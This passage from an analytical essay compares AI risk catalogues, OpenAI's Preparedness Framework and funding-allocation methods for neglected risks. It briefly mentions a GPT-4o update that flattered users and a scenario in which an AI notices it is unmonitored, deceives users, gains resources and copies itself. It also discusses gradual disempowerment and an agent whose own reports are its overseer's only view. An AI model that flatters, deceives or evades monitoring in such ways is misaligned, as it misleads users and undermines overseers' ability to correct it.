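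The persuasion case is still better evidence of selection than an ordinary coverage gap is. When a risk has never appeared in a company's documents, an outsider can't tell whether the company rejected it, gave it to another team or never considered it. OpenAI had defined persuasion, built a scale for it and scored its models, so it can't have overlooked the risk. But this is one risk at one company, and few of the other gaps in the counts have a similar history.

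### The Preparedness Framework and the 24 subdomains

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) compares the second version of the framework with all 24 risk subdomains in the MIT repository, which Saeri had helped to build. It uses *affordance analysis*, a method for studying what an object or text makes easy, difficult or impossible for its users. In the paper's terms, a policy *demands* an action if nobody can avoid taking it, *requests* an action if somebody can, and *allows* an action if the policy neither encourages nor discourages it.

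| What the framework does about a risk | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Demands evaluation | None |
| Requests some evaluation | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; governance failure; dangerous capabilities |
| Requests some research | Competitive dynamics; AI pursuing its own goals; lack of capability or robustness |
| Allows evaluation | The other 18, including disinformation, fraud, privacy and unfair discrimination |

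The exact numbers depend on some generous classifications. OpenAI's categories for weapons and cyberattacks both belong to the first subdomain in the second row. Its category for AI self-improvement accounts for the other two, because a model that speeds up AI research might develop faster than anyone can oversee it. A reader could reasonably object that testing a model's research skills does not evaluate governance failure. Coggins and colleagues also count competitive dynamics as a subject of research because of the provision on rivals' safeguards, though they point out that its purpose is to let OpenAI tolerate more danger. A stricter reading might leave two subdomains in each row, but the framework would still cover only a small minority of the catalogue.

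Coggins and colleagues' finding that OpenAI's framework demands nothing depends much more on their standard. OpenAI writes that a model with high capabilities must have sufficient safeguards before release, which sounds like a demand. Coggins and colleagues respond that the chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the group that gives safety advice, controls its resources and can reject its advice or decide without it. The board may reverse such a decision but doesn't have to. They also write that the framework is "materially nothing more" than a PDF file. This is true of any policy that a company writes for itself, so by their standard hardly any voluntary framework could demand anything. The finding is a fair warning about relying on self-regulation, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's wording is weaker than its rivals', because they didn't analyse the rivals' frameworks.

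They also criticise the 2025 version of the framework for removing the medium level, which they say encourages the release of models with medium capabilities for severe harm. The removal hardly changed anything in practice, since the 2023 version already permitted the release of medium models and OpenAI said it removed the level because the level played no part in the work.

The comparison also shows that the safety differential misses any risk that both the company and regulators leave out, even if nobody takes charge of it. OpenAI's 2026 document covers the risks regulators care about, but most of the 18 subdomains in the last row are missing from it too, including unfair discrimination, inequality and environmental harm. Manipulation is the only one of the document's four broad risks that is missing from the Preparedness Framework. California and the EU also concentrate on very large harms,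 although the definition OpenAI uses for them includes risks of more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage from a single incident, which is far below OpenAI's own threshold.

### The companies' reply

Companies can answer these comparisons by saying that their frameworks aren't meant to cover every risk. A hospital's plan for mass casualties doesn't mention broken wrists, because another department treats them. OpenAI says in its framework that it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. If the team that assesses biological weapons risks also had to assess biased hiring advice, it might do both jobs badly.

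OpenAI already divided the work this way before it dropped persuasion. In a February update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described a preparedness team that forecasts catastrophic risks, and separate teams that write the usage policies, monitor how people use the products and act against misuse. Coggins and colleagues note that OpenAI tested two of its 2025 models, o3 and o4-mini, for bias, invented facts and disallowed content, all outside the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI therefore does test for several of the 18 subdomains that the framework allows but does not require it to evaluate.

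Monitoring may also work better than pre-release testing against some kinds of manipulation. An influence operation can involve hundreds of accounts that each post something harmless. A team that investigates accounts might notice the pattern, which testers examining one answer at a time would miss. OpenAI prefers monitoring after release for influence operations, though its 2026 document doesn't explain why. It also says many persuasion risks need society-wide solutions, and it has supported state laws on labelling the origin of AI-generated content. When OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who thought the company might now be treating it as a societal and regulatory issue or as part of its existing guidelines.

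On this evidence, "orphan" is too strong a word for persuasion at OpenAI, because somebody there was working on it throughout. Maynard accepts that the company's measures were real but objects that they were discretionary, with no published thresholds, no response fixed in advance and no public record of how the company's thinking changed. The reply about division of labour doesn't answer this objection, because the public still can't see how much persuasion OpenAI's misuse teams would tolerate before asking for a release to be delayed.

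The guidelines are also a weaker protection than a condition for release. OpenAI concedes in its *Model Spec* (2025) that its released models do not yet fully reflect them. It said the same of a later revision that made human agency one of five core values, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Monitoring for misuse also won't catch a product that unintentionally harms ordinary users. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that flattered its users in the same month that it dropped persuasion. The old persuasion scale might well have missed the problem too, since it rated how convincing a model's writing was and did not measure flattery.

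In August 2026, OpenAI's tests suggested that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the company's published critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused internal work on the model until it met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. This supports the companies' case for concentrating on a few severe risks, because OpenAI had already defined the threshold and acted on it. The pause also shows the kind of safeguard OpenAI gave up for persuasion in 2025, when it dropped the level at which it would have had to stop.

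Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because of Astra's cyber capabilities. Cyberattacks had been on the list since 2023 and easily pass Maynard's first two filters. If OpenAI also chose to add a threshold for manipulation to the framework, that would count against the view that companies address such risks only when a law requires it.

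## The view that little work on a risk does not show that more is needed

Even if a company drops a risk for bad reasons, a charity with money for one more researcher still has to decide whether that risk is the best use of the money. That depends on how much the researcher would achieve there compared with elsewhere. Economists call the good done by the next unit of effort its *marginal value*, as distinct from the average value of the effort so far. A count of papers or laws roughly measures past effort, which is only one of the things that affect marginal value.

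People who allocate research money therefore object when someone presents a coverage gap as a reason to fund work. Many of them use a method from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited time and money. The funder Coefficient Giving created the method, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives it as a formula. 80,000 Hours gives career advice to people who want to do good, so it mostly compares broad problems, such as global health and factory farming, but the same reasoning applies to a list of AI risks.

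### The three factors

The method rates a problem on its importance, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours calls the first two scale and solvability.

| Factor | What it asks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | How much good would it do to solve the problem? | Good done / share of the problem solved |
| Tractability | If resources doubled, how much of the problem would that solve? | Share of the problem solved / percentage increase in resources |
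| Neglectedness | How much work is already under way? | Percentage increase in resources / extra person |

Multiplying the three ratios cancels out the share of the problem solved and the percentage increase in resources. This leaves the good done per extra person, which is the marginal value. The calculation works the same way with money instead of people.

Suppose that voice-cloning fraud costs the public £500 million a year, that 50 researchers work on preventing it, and that a 1 per cent increase in research would prevent 0.2 per cent of it. One more researcher would be a 2 per cent increase, which would prevent 0.4 per cent of the fraud, or £2 million a year. If there were already 500 researchers and nothing else changed, one more would prevent £200,000 of fraud a year.

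In this framework, *neglectedness* means only that few resources go to a problem, so it is closer to low coverage than to neglect.

### Logarithmic returns

The framework usually assumes diminishing returns, meaning that people take the best opportunities first and those who come later achieve less. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford, argued that in a field with many different problems, the benefits tend to grow with the logarithm of the resources. Going from 10 researchers to 20 would then achieve as much as going from 100 to 200.

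Cotton-Barratt's evidence comes mostly from science and industry. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed in 1978 that the number of first-rate discoveries grew steadily while the resources for science grew exponentially, as one would expect if returns were logarithmic. The number of new drugs approved in the United States has also grown at a roughly steady rate despite exponentially growing spending, though Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that there may be other reasons. None of his examples concerns AI safety, so the rule is only a reasonable starting assumption there.

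If returns are logarithmic and two risks are equally tractable, the marginal value of work on each is proportional to its importance divided by the resources already spent on it. The figures below are invented.

| | Larger risk | Smaller risk |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 20 | 1 |
| Researchers | 100 | 10 |
| Marginal value (importance / researchers) | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The next researcher would do twice as much good on the larger risk, even though ten times as many people already work on it. The larger risk would remain the better choice until 200 people worked on it. Someone who counted researchers would still report the smaller risk as the gap.

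Under these assumptions, the number of researchers working on each risk should be proportional to its importance. Of the 110 people in the example, about 105 should work on the larger risk and five on the smaller one, so the smaller risk, which appears to be the gap, has twice as many researchers as it should. But this result depends on tractability. If the same percentage increase in effort solved only a third as much of the larger risk, its score would fall to 0.07 and the smaller risk would be the better choice.

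More work is also usually still useful in a crowded field. In the example, the value of another researcher on the larger risk falls only from 0.2 to 0.198 after one person joins. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Selecting the appropriate model for diminishing returns* (2017) warns against assuming that returns fall as sharply as people often think. A funder who assumes that a field has a fixed funding gap, and that money beyond it is useless, will tend to leave popular subjects too early.

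Cotton-Barratt expects the rule to fail at the very start and very end of a field. He cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler in which the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of all contributors in mature fields, but with the square root in new ones. With square-root returns, a field with a tenth as many researchers has about three times the marginal value, rather than ten. In the example, the larger risk would then be more than six times as good a choice as the smaller one. Much AI safety research is new, so the logarithmic formula may overstate the advantage of small fields. Cotton-Barratt is unsure, though, whether the number of contributors is a good measure of progress.

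If nobody does a piece of research now, someone will probably do it later, so an extra researcher often produces a result sooner rather than one that would never have existed. In a related post, Cotton-Barratt therefore values work on a problem by comparing what would happen with and without the extra investment. For example, if a charity pays for a safety test that a company would have built a year later, its money makes the test available one year earlier. This is why Delaney and colleagues tried to predict which gaps companies would fill.

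### When work pays only above a threshold

Some work achieves almost nothing until it is complete. For example, to study how AI agents from rival companies trade, researchers might need a simulated market that all the agents can use, and a half-built one would be no use. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt models single problems this way, as completely solved once resources reach a critical amount.

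Suppose that the smaller risk in the example has a threshold of 15 researchers, and that solving it is worth 1.

| Researchers already there | Good done by one more | Researchers needed to reach 15 | Good done by each of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 14 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The empty field is now the worst place for a new researcher, and the field with 14 people is the best. The best choice also depends on the size of the grant. A charity that can pay for one person should choose the larger risk, where that person achieves 0.2, over a smaller risk with ten researchers, where an eleventh achieves nothing. With money for five people, the two risks are about equally good choices.

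New fields can have a milder version of the same problem. The first person to work on a risk may have no textbook, experienced colleagues or data, and may have to spend a year persuading others that the subject exists. Someone who joins an established topic can produce results much sooner. A funder who spreads money thinly over many empty categories could fund this early groundwork repeatedly without getting far in any of them.

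But a threshold is a weaker argument against entering a small field when nobody knows where it is. Suppose a problem is as likely to need between 10 and 100 researchers as between 100 and 1,000. Someone who joins ten others is then more likely to be the person who solves it than someone who joins a hundred. Cotton-Barratt uses similar reasoning to argue that the expected benefits of work on a problem of unknown difficulty often grow roughly with the logarithm of the work done, even if the actual benefits come all at once.

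80,000 Hours also accepts that returns might increase at very small scales but doubts that this is common, because early work provides valuable information. A first study that fails can still show other researchers whether the problem is worth their time. This argument is good if the study is cheap and its author reports the failure. It is much weaker if researchers need an expensive simulation before they can learn anything.

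### Good reasons for an empty category

80,000 Hours writes that neglectedness is a good sign only when others neglect a problem "for bad reasons". A category in a gap analysis could be empty for several good reasons.

A risk may get little work because the problem is too hard. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which accounts in some way for almost two-thirds of ill health worldwide. Only a few research institutes try to prevent it at its source, and many scientists avoid the problem because they think it is very hard to solve. The welfare of AI systems may be a similar case. None of the federal documents in Hung and colleagues' study mentions it. Researchers have no agreed way to tell whether an AI system can suffer, and a legislator who wanted to protect such systems would struggle to decide what counts as harm.

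Work can also be premature. A researcher who wanted to study how customers' AI agents bargain with each other would have had nothing to observe before such agents were on sale. Findings from studying a system too early may no longer apply when a different design replaces it. Waiting has drawbacks too, particularly if the remedy is a law that takes years to pass, so an analyst should ask what would have to change before work became useful and how much warning there would be.

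Publishing research can do harm. A realistic test of whether a model helps people make a biological weapon may contain questions, and especially answers, that would help an attacker. Researchers have good reason to keep such a test private or publish only a summary, so a count of public papers will miss their work. In a few cases it may be best not to do the research at all, if the results would help attackers much more than defenders.

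Other work may already be solving the problem. 80,000 Hours calls this *indirect effort*. Its example is again ageing, where most of the progress probably comes from general biomedical research, which has far more money than research on ageing itself. Indirect effort could also reduce many AI risks. A company that makes its chatbot invent fewer facts will also reduce bad medical and legal advice, even if none of its papers mentions medicine or law. Because indirect effort is hard to measure, 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort and lowers its estimate of the problem's tractability to compensate. An analyst who leaves out both the indirect effort and the adjustment will overestimate the value of new work.

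Finally, reducing a risk may require laws, courts or police more than research. If a company uses AI to cut its workers' pay, stronger employment rights may help them more than another paper on automation. Research can still help legislators choose the right rule, but once they know which rule is needed, the obstacle is passing and enforcing it, and a shortage of papers would matter little.

A risk can also be neglected for bad reasons. 80,000 Hours suggests asking whether markets, governments or other people who want to do good are likely to solve the problem, and whether it falls between two academic disciplines. Multi-agent risks seem neglected for several such reasons, since unclear accountability puts off both companies and lawmakers, and the subject lies between economics and computer science. AI welfare is harder to judge. The difficulty of the subject is a good reason why little work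 has been done on it, but if AI systems have interests, they can't defend them by voting or buying things, and few people yet give those interests any weight. 80,000 Hours thinks that problems other people don't value are particularly promising for someone who does.

### Criticisms of the framework

Many effective altruists have themselves criticised the framework. A common complaint is that the formula is redundant, because anyone who knows all three ratios already knows the good done per extra person, and it would be simpler to estimate that directly. Oesterheld (2017) makes the related point in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* that the product equals expected value only under certain idealised definitions, which probably don't describe how people use the three factors. *Effective Altruism*, an essay on the blog Thing of Things, also observes that very few people try to solve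 the equation.

Supporters reply that the separate factors are easier to estimate and to check. Few people could guess how much good another £100,000 of research on AI agents would do, but people might still make a reasonable guess at how bad the problem is and find out how many people work on it. 80,000 Hours agrees that comparing costs and benefits directly is sensible where the data exist, but says that original research and political campaigns seldom provide such data. Most work on AI risks is one of these two, so the reply is fairly strong here.

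The formula also fails when nobody works on a problem, because no percentage increase can turn zero into one. This makes it hard to combine with a gap analysis, where an empty category is the most striking possible finding. 80,000 Hours avoids this difficulty by assuming that at least $1 million goes to any problem unless a comprehensive search shows otherwise, on the grounds that even obscure problems usually have somebody working on them. Analysts could treat their zeros the same way, particularly those that come from a limited search, such as Delaney and colleagues' zero for multi-agent safety.

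Defining a problem narrowly can also make it look neglected. Suppose an analyst divides the larger risk in the example into 20 equal parts, each with an importance of 1 and five researchers. Each part scores 0.2, the same as the whole. But if the analyst gives one part the importance of the whole risk, its score rises to 4. 80,000 Hours therefore tells users to assess importance and neglectedness for the same problem. Analysts can't follow this advice in a gap analysis without a benchmark of need, because they have no measure of importance to divide.

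The number of people in a field can also be a poor guide to how much more work it needs, because problems differ in size. A problem that has a hundred researchers but needs ten thousand may be much further from solved than one that has ten and needs twelve. Oesterheld argues that it is difficult to infer the value of the next dollar from the resources already invested, because the curves relating the two differ in scale and shape from problem to problem. Multiplying by tractability is supposed to correct for this, but tractability is the hardest factor to estimate.

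Critics also ask why other funders have stayed away. If all funders had the same aims and good information, they would move money from less useful fields to more useful ones until the next dollar did equal good in every field that had any funding. An empty field would then not be worth entering. 80,000 Hours answers that society's ways of doing good are far from efficient. Each argument can be right about different funders. AI companies choose research partly for commercial reasons, so their lack of interest in a topic is weak evidence that the public wouldn't benefit from it. It would be a better reason for caution if several charities had studied the topic carefully and declined to fund it.

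Perhaps the most practical criticism is that the framework rates problems, while funders pay for projects. A crowded field can contain an excellent project that nobody has funded, such as a study of bias by a team that has just obtained a large employer's hiring records, and a nearly empty field might have no team able to do the work. 80,000 Hours partly allows for this with a separate score for personal fit, because the best people in a field often achieve 10 to 100 times as much as the typical person. A funder with two detailed proposals should compare them directly, and needs the three factors mainly to decide which fields to search for proposals.

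### Gap analysis as a first step

Defenders of gap analysis can accept most of this. The framework itself requires an estimate of existing effort, and producing one requires some kind of count. A language model can sort hundreds of documents by risk far more cheaply than a funder can interview researchers in 24 fields. The results can also correct a false impression that plenty of people are already working on a much-discussed topic.

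A count of documents is still a poor substitute for the figures the framework calls for. 80,000 Hours measures neglectedness by annual spending, full-time staff or active supporters, using whichever accounts for most of the resources. Papers are a product of this effort, and some kinds of work produce many more papers than others. A bill that never passed counts as one document in the federal data, but it may have taken an afternoon to write.

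80,000 Hours' scoring system gives an idea of how large a gap must be to matter. It adds together scores for three factors, and every two points represent a tenfold difference. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident that one problem is a better choice than another only if it leads by at least four points, a hundredfold difference, and it regards a lead of three or less as a close call. In Hung and colleagues' data, 332 federal documents mention AI system security and nine mention multi-agent risks. If documents were a fair measure of effort, this 37-fold difference would give multi-agent risks a lead of about 3.1 points. This is one of the largest gaps in the study, but it would fall short of four points unless multi-agent risks were also more important or more tractable.

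A shortlist based on gaps can introduce a funder to a small field, but it will also leave out a crowded field that should have even more people, like the one working on the larger risk in the example. A funder could avoid this by choosing some risks because little work has been done on them and others because they are severe, then checking both groups for good reasons not to add more work.

A small grant could pay for much of this checking for the risks that have had little study. For example, it could cover a few months' salary for a researcher to ask people who have tried to study interactions between AI agents what stopped them. If they lacked a simulated market, a funder could pay for one. If the agents changed so quickly that the results were out of date before anyone could use them, it might be better to wait.

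## The view that the catalogues themselves are incomplete

A funder who checks every listed gap can still miss the most neglected risk, because it may be an *unlisted risk*, one that appears in no catalogue. Critics who make this point think that better counts of papers or laws would not help much, and that researchers should spend more time looking for risks missing from the catalogues.

The team behind the MIT repository, the largest catalogue, accepts part of this criticism. ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* reports the team's warning that the repository might lack some risks because of the researchers' own biases, because new problems keep emerging, and because some risks are specific to one field. The repository is compiled from 74 documents, so it will also lack any risk that appears in none of them.

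The rules for choosing documents make this worse. Slattery and colleagues exclude work on a single category of risk, so a new risk that has only its own paper should not enter the catalogue until somebody includes it in a broader list. They don't seem to apply the rule strictly, since they accepted Hammond and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), which covers one category. But they accepted 22 of the 44 documents that people recommended between May 2024 and March 2025, and only 9 of the next 78, so either they have become more selective or the suggestions have got worse.

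### Three kinds of omission

A catalogue can omit a risk because nobody has described it yet. When manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators around 1930, the gases seemed much safer than the ones they replaced, which were poisonous or flammable. A careful list of the hazards of refrigeration in 1960 would have included fire and poisoning but not damage to the ozone layer, because chemists did not describe that danger until 1974. Nobody can give a current example for AI, since any risk that someone can name has already been described.

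A catalogue can also list risks separately but omit the danger they pose in combination. Suppose that most banks in a country use the same AI system to block suspicious payments. An attacker exploits a weakness in it, and it starts blocking wages and rent. The banks can't go back to manual checks because they have dismissed the staff who did them. The repository has a subdomain for security weaknesses and another for overreliance on AI. Each bank might cope with either problem alone, but the two problems together could stop payments across the country for days. A gap analysis could record that one law covers security and another covers overreliance, without showing that neither covers the combination.

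Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the repository does not capture interactions between risks. Yet in describing dangerous capabilities, they warn that the worst scenarios are likely to involve several at once. For example, an AI system might notice when nobody is monitoring it, deceive its users, persuade them to give it resources and use those to copy itself.

Listing every combination isn't practical, because 24 subdomains form 276 pairs and 2,024 groups of three, most of them unimportant. Someone has to work out how a particular combination would cause harm. Hammond and colleagues did this for AI systems that interact with each other. They describe three ways such systems fail (miscoordination, conflict and collusion) and seven factors that can contribute, such as network effects and agents that lack information about each other. Their work became part of the catalogue, so a risk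 from interactions can get an entry once someone has studied it. But many combinations, like the one at the banks, don't depend on AI systems dealing with each other.

The third kind of omission is a slow social change with no single event to list. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that incremental progress in AI could lead to an existential catastrophe, a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. In their view, economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of this work, institutions depend less on people and have less reason to look after them.

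Competition drives the process, because a company that keeps slower human workers may lose customers to one that replaces them. The losses can also reinforce each other. People who have lost their wages have less money to support a political campaign, and a government that collects most of its tax from AI companies has less reason to listen to them. All of this could happen without a sudden advance in AI or a system with hostile goals. Incident trackers and tests of individual models might not detect it.

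The closest subdomain in the MIT AI Risk Repository is loss of human agency and autonomy. *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines this as people handing key decisions to AI, or AI reducing their control, so that they may feel disempowered or become less able to think for themselves. The definition partly overlaps with Kulveit and colleagues' account, in which even a person who never used AI could lose influence because employers and officials no longer needed her. A third of the documents in the repository's 65-document edition mentioned loss of agency, so an analyst could conclude that the subject was reasonably well covered even if none of those documents discussed the wider process.

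The scenario may be wrong. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If workers who lost their jobs persuaded governments to restrict AI, the process might stop halfway. It is also hard to say what would count as evidence against a change with no clear beginning. These are good reasons not to devote many resources to the scenario yet, but weaker reasons to leave it out of a catalogue that already includes risks as uncertain as the suffering of AI systems.

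### From 23 subdomains to 24

The repository grew from 777 entries in August 2024 to 1,725 in December 2025, while the number of subdomains rose only from 23 to 24. The MIT AI Risk Initiative still reported 23 subdomains at the end of December 2024. *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, lists the added subdomain, multi-agent risks, as new in the April 2025 edition, which had 1,612 entries. That edition included Hammond and colleagues' report, published two months earlier.

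Such a small change could mean that the categories are nearly complete. If the taxonomy lacked several major kinds of risk, hundreds of new entries should have included some of them. In December 2025, the MIT AI Risk Initiative added two lists built from real incidents, one from 499 and the other from 135, and neither led to a new subdomain. The share of entries that fit nowhere in the taxonomy was 13 per cent both before and after that update.

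Or it could mean that coders fit new ideas into old categories. When they sort the risks in an update, their stated aim is "consistency with prior classifications". The December 2024 update included a framework by Simon Coghlan and Christine Parker on harm to animals, which covers deliberate and accidental harm as well as benefits that animals miss out on. None of the 24 definitions mentions animals, and the examples in the definition of environmental harm are energy use, materials and carbon footprints.

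In December 2025, the repository also added a paper on the risk of slow social change without creating a subdomain for that risk. The paper, Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), describes a gradual loss of control in which AI displaces workers until people can't afford what they need to survive. Chin stresses that no single agent or defining event causes it. Anyone who searches the database can find the paper, but an analyst who counts laws by subdomain can't tell whether any of them deals with this risk.

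The number of subdomains is also a poor measure of how many kinds of risk there are. Across the drafts that Slattery and colleagues publish, the number fell and then rose.

| Version | Entries sorted | Subdomains | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second draft | About 100 | 24 | Separate categories for autonomous weapons and for misrepresentation |
| Third draft | About 200 | 22 | Neither has its own category any more |
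| August 2024 | 777 | 23 | Dangerous capabilities split off from AI pursuing its own goals |
| December 2024 | Over 1,000 | 23 | None |
| April 2025 | 1,612 | 24 | Multi-agent risks added |
| December 2025 | 1,725 | 24 | None |

Between the drafts, autonomous weapons became one example within a broader subdomain on cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, though they were no less of a concern. After a coder had sorted the last 577 of the original entries, Slattery and colleagues made dangerous capabilities a separate subdomain to distinguish what an AI system can do from how it behaves. The sorting led to no other changes to the categories, which supports the view that the taxonomy can hold what people had already published. They claim only that much, and considered the taxonomy complete "for the set of risks described in the AI risks database".

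They also concede that starting from an existing framework, in their case a list of risks from language models, creates a "lens". This may have made it easier for the coders to recognise harms that resemble those of a chatbot. A fairer test would be to ask people who had never seen the taxonomy to group the newer entries themselves. If they put harm to animals or gradual loss of control in a separate group, the number of subdomains would have stayed stable more because of the coders' habits than because the list was complete.

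The late addition of multi-agent risks also affects how documents score, because Slattery and colleagues check every document against the current taxonomy, including those written years before the category existed. Based on the published percentages, about three of the 65 documents in the April 2025 edition mentioned these risks, and about five of the 74 do now. If the older scores have not changed, two of the nine newest documents mention them, a far higher rate than among the rest. Nine documents are too few to establish a trend, but the low overall figure partly reflects the age of the collection. Coders may also have put relevant risks from older documents in other categories before this one existed, and the count will still omit them unless someone went back to look for them.

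### Estimating what is missing from the overlap between lists

Biologists can estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and later catching a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish.

In principle, the same reasoning works for lists of risks. Suppose that one list has 20 risks, another has 15, and 10 are on both. The first list includes two-thirds of the risks on the second. If it also includes two-thirds of all the risks there are, the total is 30:

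estimated total = (risks on list A × risks on list B) / risks on both = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

The two lists together have only 25 different risks, so about five would be missing from both.

The calculation assumes that the authors worked independently. If one copied from the other, the lists overlap more and the estimate is too low. Suppose that the second author took five of the ten shared risks from the first list and would not have thought of them otherwise. Without those five, the second list would have 10 risks, five of them shared, and the estimated total would be (20 × 10) / 5, or 40. The estimated number of missing risks would then be 15 instead of five.

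Lists of AI risks are not independent. The repository contains three by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, from 2021, 2022 and 2023, and Slattery and colleagues describe some of the risks in them as near-identical. Even authors who don't copy each other tend to think of the same well-known risks, such as biased hiring, and forget the same obscure ones, which also lowers the estimate. Specialised lists cause the opposite error. A list of frauds and a list of harms to animals might share no risks, in which case the formula would involve dividing by zero.

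The repository's subdomains are too broad for this purpose. The fullest document in the current edition covers 20 of the 24, and the fullest in an earlier version of the paper covered 19. Two documents with that coverage must share at least 15 subdomains, so the formula cannot give a total above about 25. The taxonomy would look almost complete, but only because the team drew up the subdomains from the documents. A useful estimate would have to compare individual risks, and someone would have to decide whether, say, "loss of autonomy" on one list and "overdependence" on another are the same risk.

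Slattery and colleagues don't estimate what all the documents miss. The lists of 20 and 15 risks are made-up examples of the method. Even a careful estimate would include only risks that had some chance of getting onto a list, just as the biologists' estimate leaves out fish too small for the net. It can suggest that authors have overlooked risks that others know about, but it can't count risks that nobody has imagined.

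### Ways to look beyond the lists

*Horizon scanning* means regularly collecting early signs of change, such as new patents, preprints or unusual complaints, and asking experts which could become important. The MIT team does something similar twice a year when it reviews documents that the public and other researchers have suggested. But the team usually finds a risk only after somebody has put it on a list. Kulveit and colleagues' paper came out in January 2025 and is not among the 74 documents. Chin's version of gradual loss of control reached the repository eleven months later, as part of a list of six catastrophic risks. A scan that also accepted papers about a single risk could have found the idea much sooner.

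In a *scenario exercise*, people start from different assumptions about the future and work out what might go wrong in each case. The UK's Government Office for Science did this for advanced AI in 2023. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, its scenarios explored five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how countries relate to each other. Varying several of these at once can reveal combinations that a list would miss. For example, a weakness that is a minor problem when a few companies use an AI system could be a national emergency if every hospital used that system.

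The repository includes the British report, but splits it into separate entries for individual risks. This leaves out the account of how one development leads to another, which is probably the most useful part of a scenario. Scenarios also depend on who takes part, so a group of AI researchers might not think of a problem that would be obvious to a nurse or a payroll clerk.

*System-based hazard analysis* comes from industries such as aviation, where accidents can happen even when every component works as designed. In one well-known version, developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent, then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information the controllers receive. For each action a controller can take, they ask what would happen if the controller didn't take it, took it when it shouldn't, took it too early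 or too late, or continued it for the wrong length of time.

Suppose a shop lets an AI agent approve refunds, and a manager can suspend it. The agent also writes the weekly report that the manager reads. An analyst who asked what could delay a suspension would notice that the manager learns about the agent's mistakes only from the agent. Even an honest report would hide a fault that badly affects a few customers if it gave only total refunds. A list of AI risks might include inaccurate agents and poor oversight, but it wouldn't lead anyone to this flaw.

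Chin's paper applies a related but simpler method to AI, tracing the steps by which a hazard leads to harm. For gradual loss of control, these run from more capable AI through its widespread use to the loss of jobs and then of basic necessities. Laying out the steps helps show where someone could intervene. Chin concludes that much of the work would have to come late in the chain, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. But the paper starts with six risks chosen in advance, so it is better evidence that the method can explain a known risk than that it can find a new one.

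All three methods can produce long lists of possible problems, many of them far-fetched, and none has a reliable rule for when to stop. A hazard analysis also needs a system that is defined well enough to diagram. It would suit the shop or the banks much better than an economy-wide change, where nobody could put every controller on one diagram.

### Whether an unlisted risk can guide a budget

Defenders of gap analysis can reply that this criticism applies to any list and that a funder can't act on it. A charity can't hire someone to work on a risk that nobody has thought of, or compare its importance with that of voice-cloning fraud. Neil Thompson of MIT described the repository to ITPro as a starting point, "a comprehensive checklist" for finding shortcomings in how organisations respond. An incomplete checklist can still show that everyone is working on one risk and ignoring another of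 similar importance.

This is a good reply about risks that nobody has described. But a funder can pay for a search for them and judge it by whether it finds risks that specialists take seriously and that the catalogue didn't already list under another name. If two or three rounds produced only new wordings of old entries, the money would be better spent elsewhere.

Some precautions also work without anyone knowing what will go wrong. If the banks in the example had enough staff to check payments by hand, they could keep paying wages whether the AI system failed because of an attack, a faulty update or something nobody had foreseen. Such precautions are expensive, though, and a bank that can't say what it is guarding against may struggle to justify the cost to its shareholders.

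The reply is much weaker for combinations of known risks and for slow social change, because people have already described many of these, so funders can treat proposals to study them like any others. Kulveit and colleagues ask for more research and data collection on the loss of human influence. A study could begin with governments that already get little revenue from taxing wages, such as those of some oil exporters, and examine how well they serve people whose work they don't depend on.

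## Whether coverage can be counted reliably

Even a complete catalogue would be of little use if two people counting the same work got different numbers. Researchers can miss documents, leave out a field that contains relevant work, put documents in the wrong category, or give a short note the same weight as a five-year project. Published gap analyses contain examples of all these errors. Some barely change a ranking, while others could create a false gap or hide a real one.

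### Papers that a search misses

Delaney and colleagues first reported 61 papers on safe AI development from three companies, and later reported 80 from the same companies over the same period. They don't explain the 31 per cent increase in their summaries. With the higher count, two research approaches had no papers, down from three, but they still expected the same three approaches to progress slowly without outside help. It is reassuring that the prediction didn't change, although it also depended on companies' incentives.

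The 80 papers were still not a full set. Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, commented on Stein-Perlman's post about the study that the study had missed about half of the company's interpretability papers. He listed three missing papers and two more that he would include because the study defined research on human feedback so broadly. He also listed two blog posts that he thought were as good as the Anthropic "circuit updates" the study had counted as papers.

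Oscar Delaney replied that most of these papers had not turned up in either of the team's searches, one of which was for keywords in preprint titles and the other for papers linked on the companies' websites. He accepted that this was a limitation but declined to add the papers, because doing so would be ad hoc and treat the companies inconsistently. On the blog posts, he said the team let each company decide what counts as a paper, and Anthropic described its updates as papers on its website.

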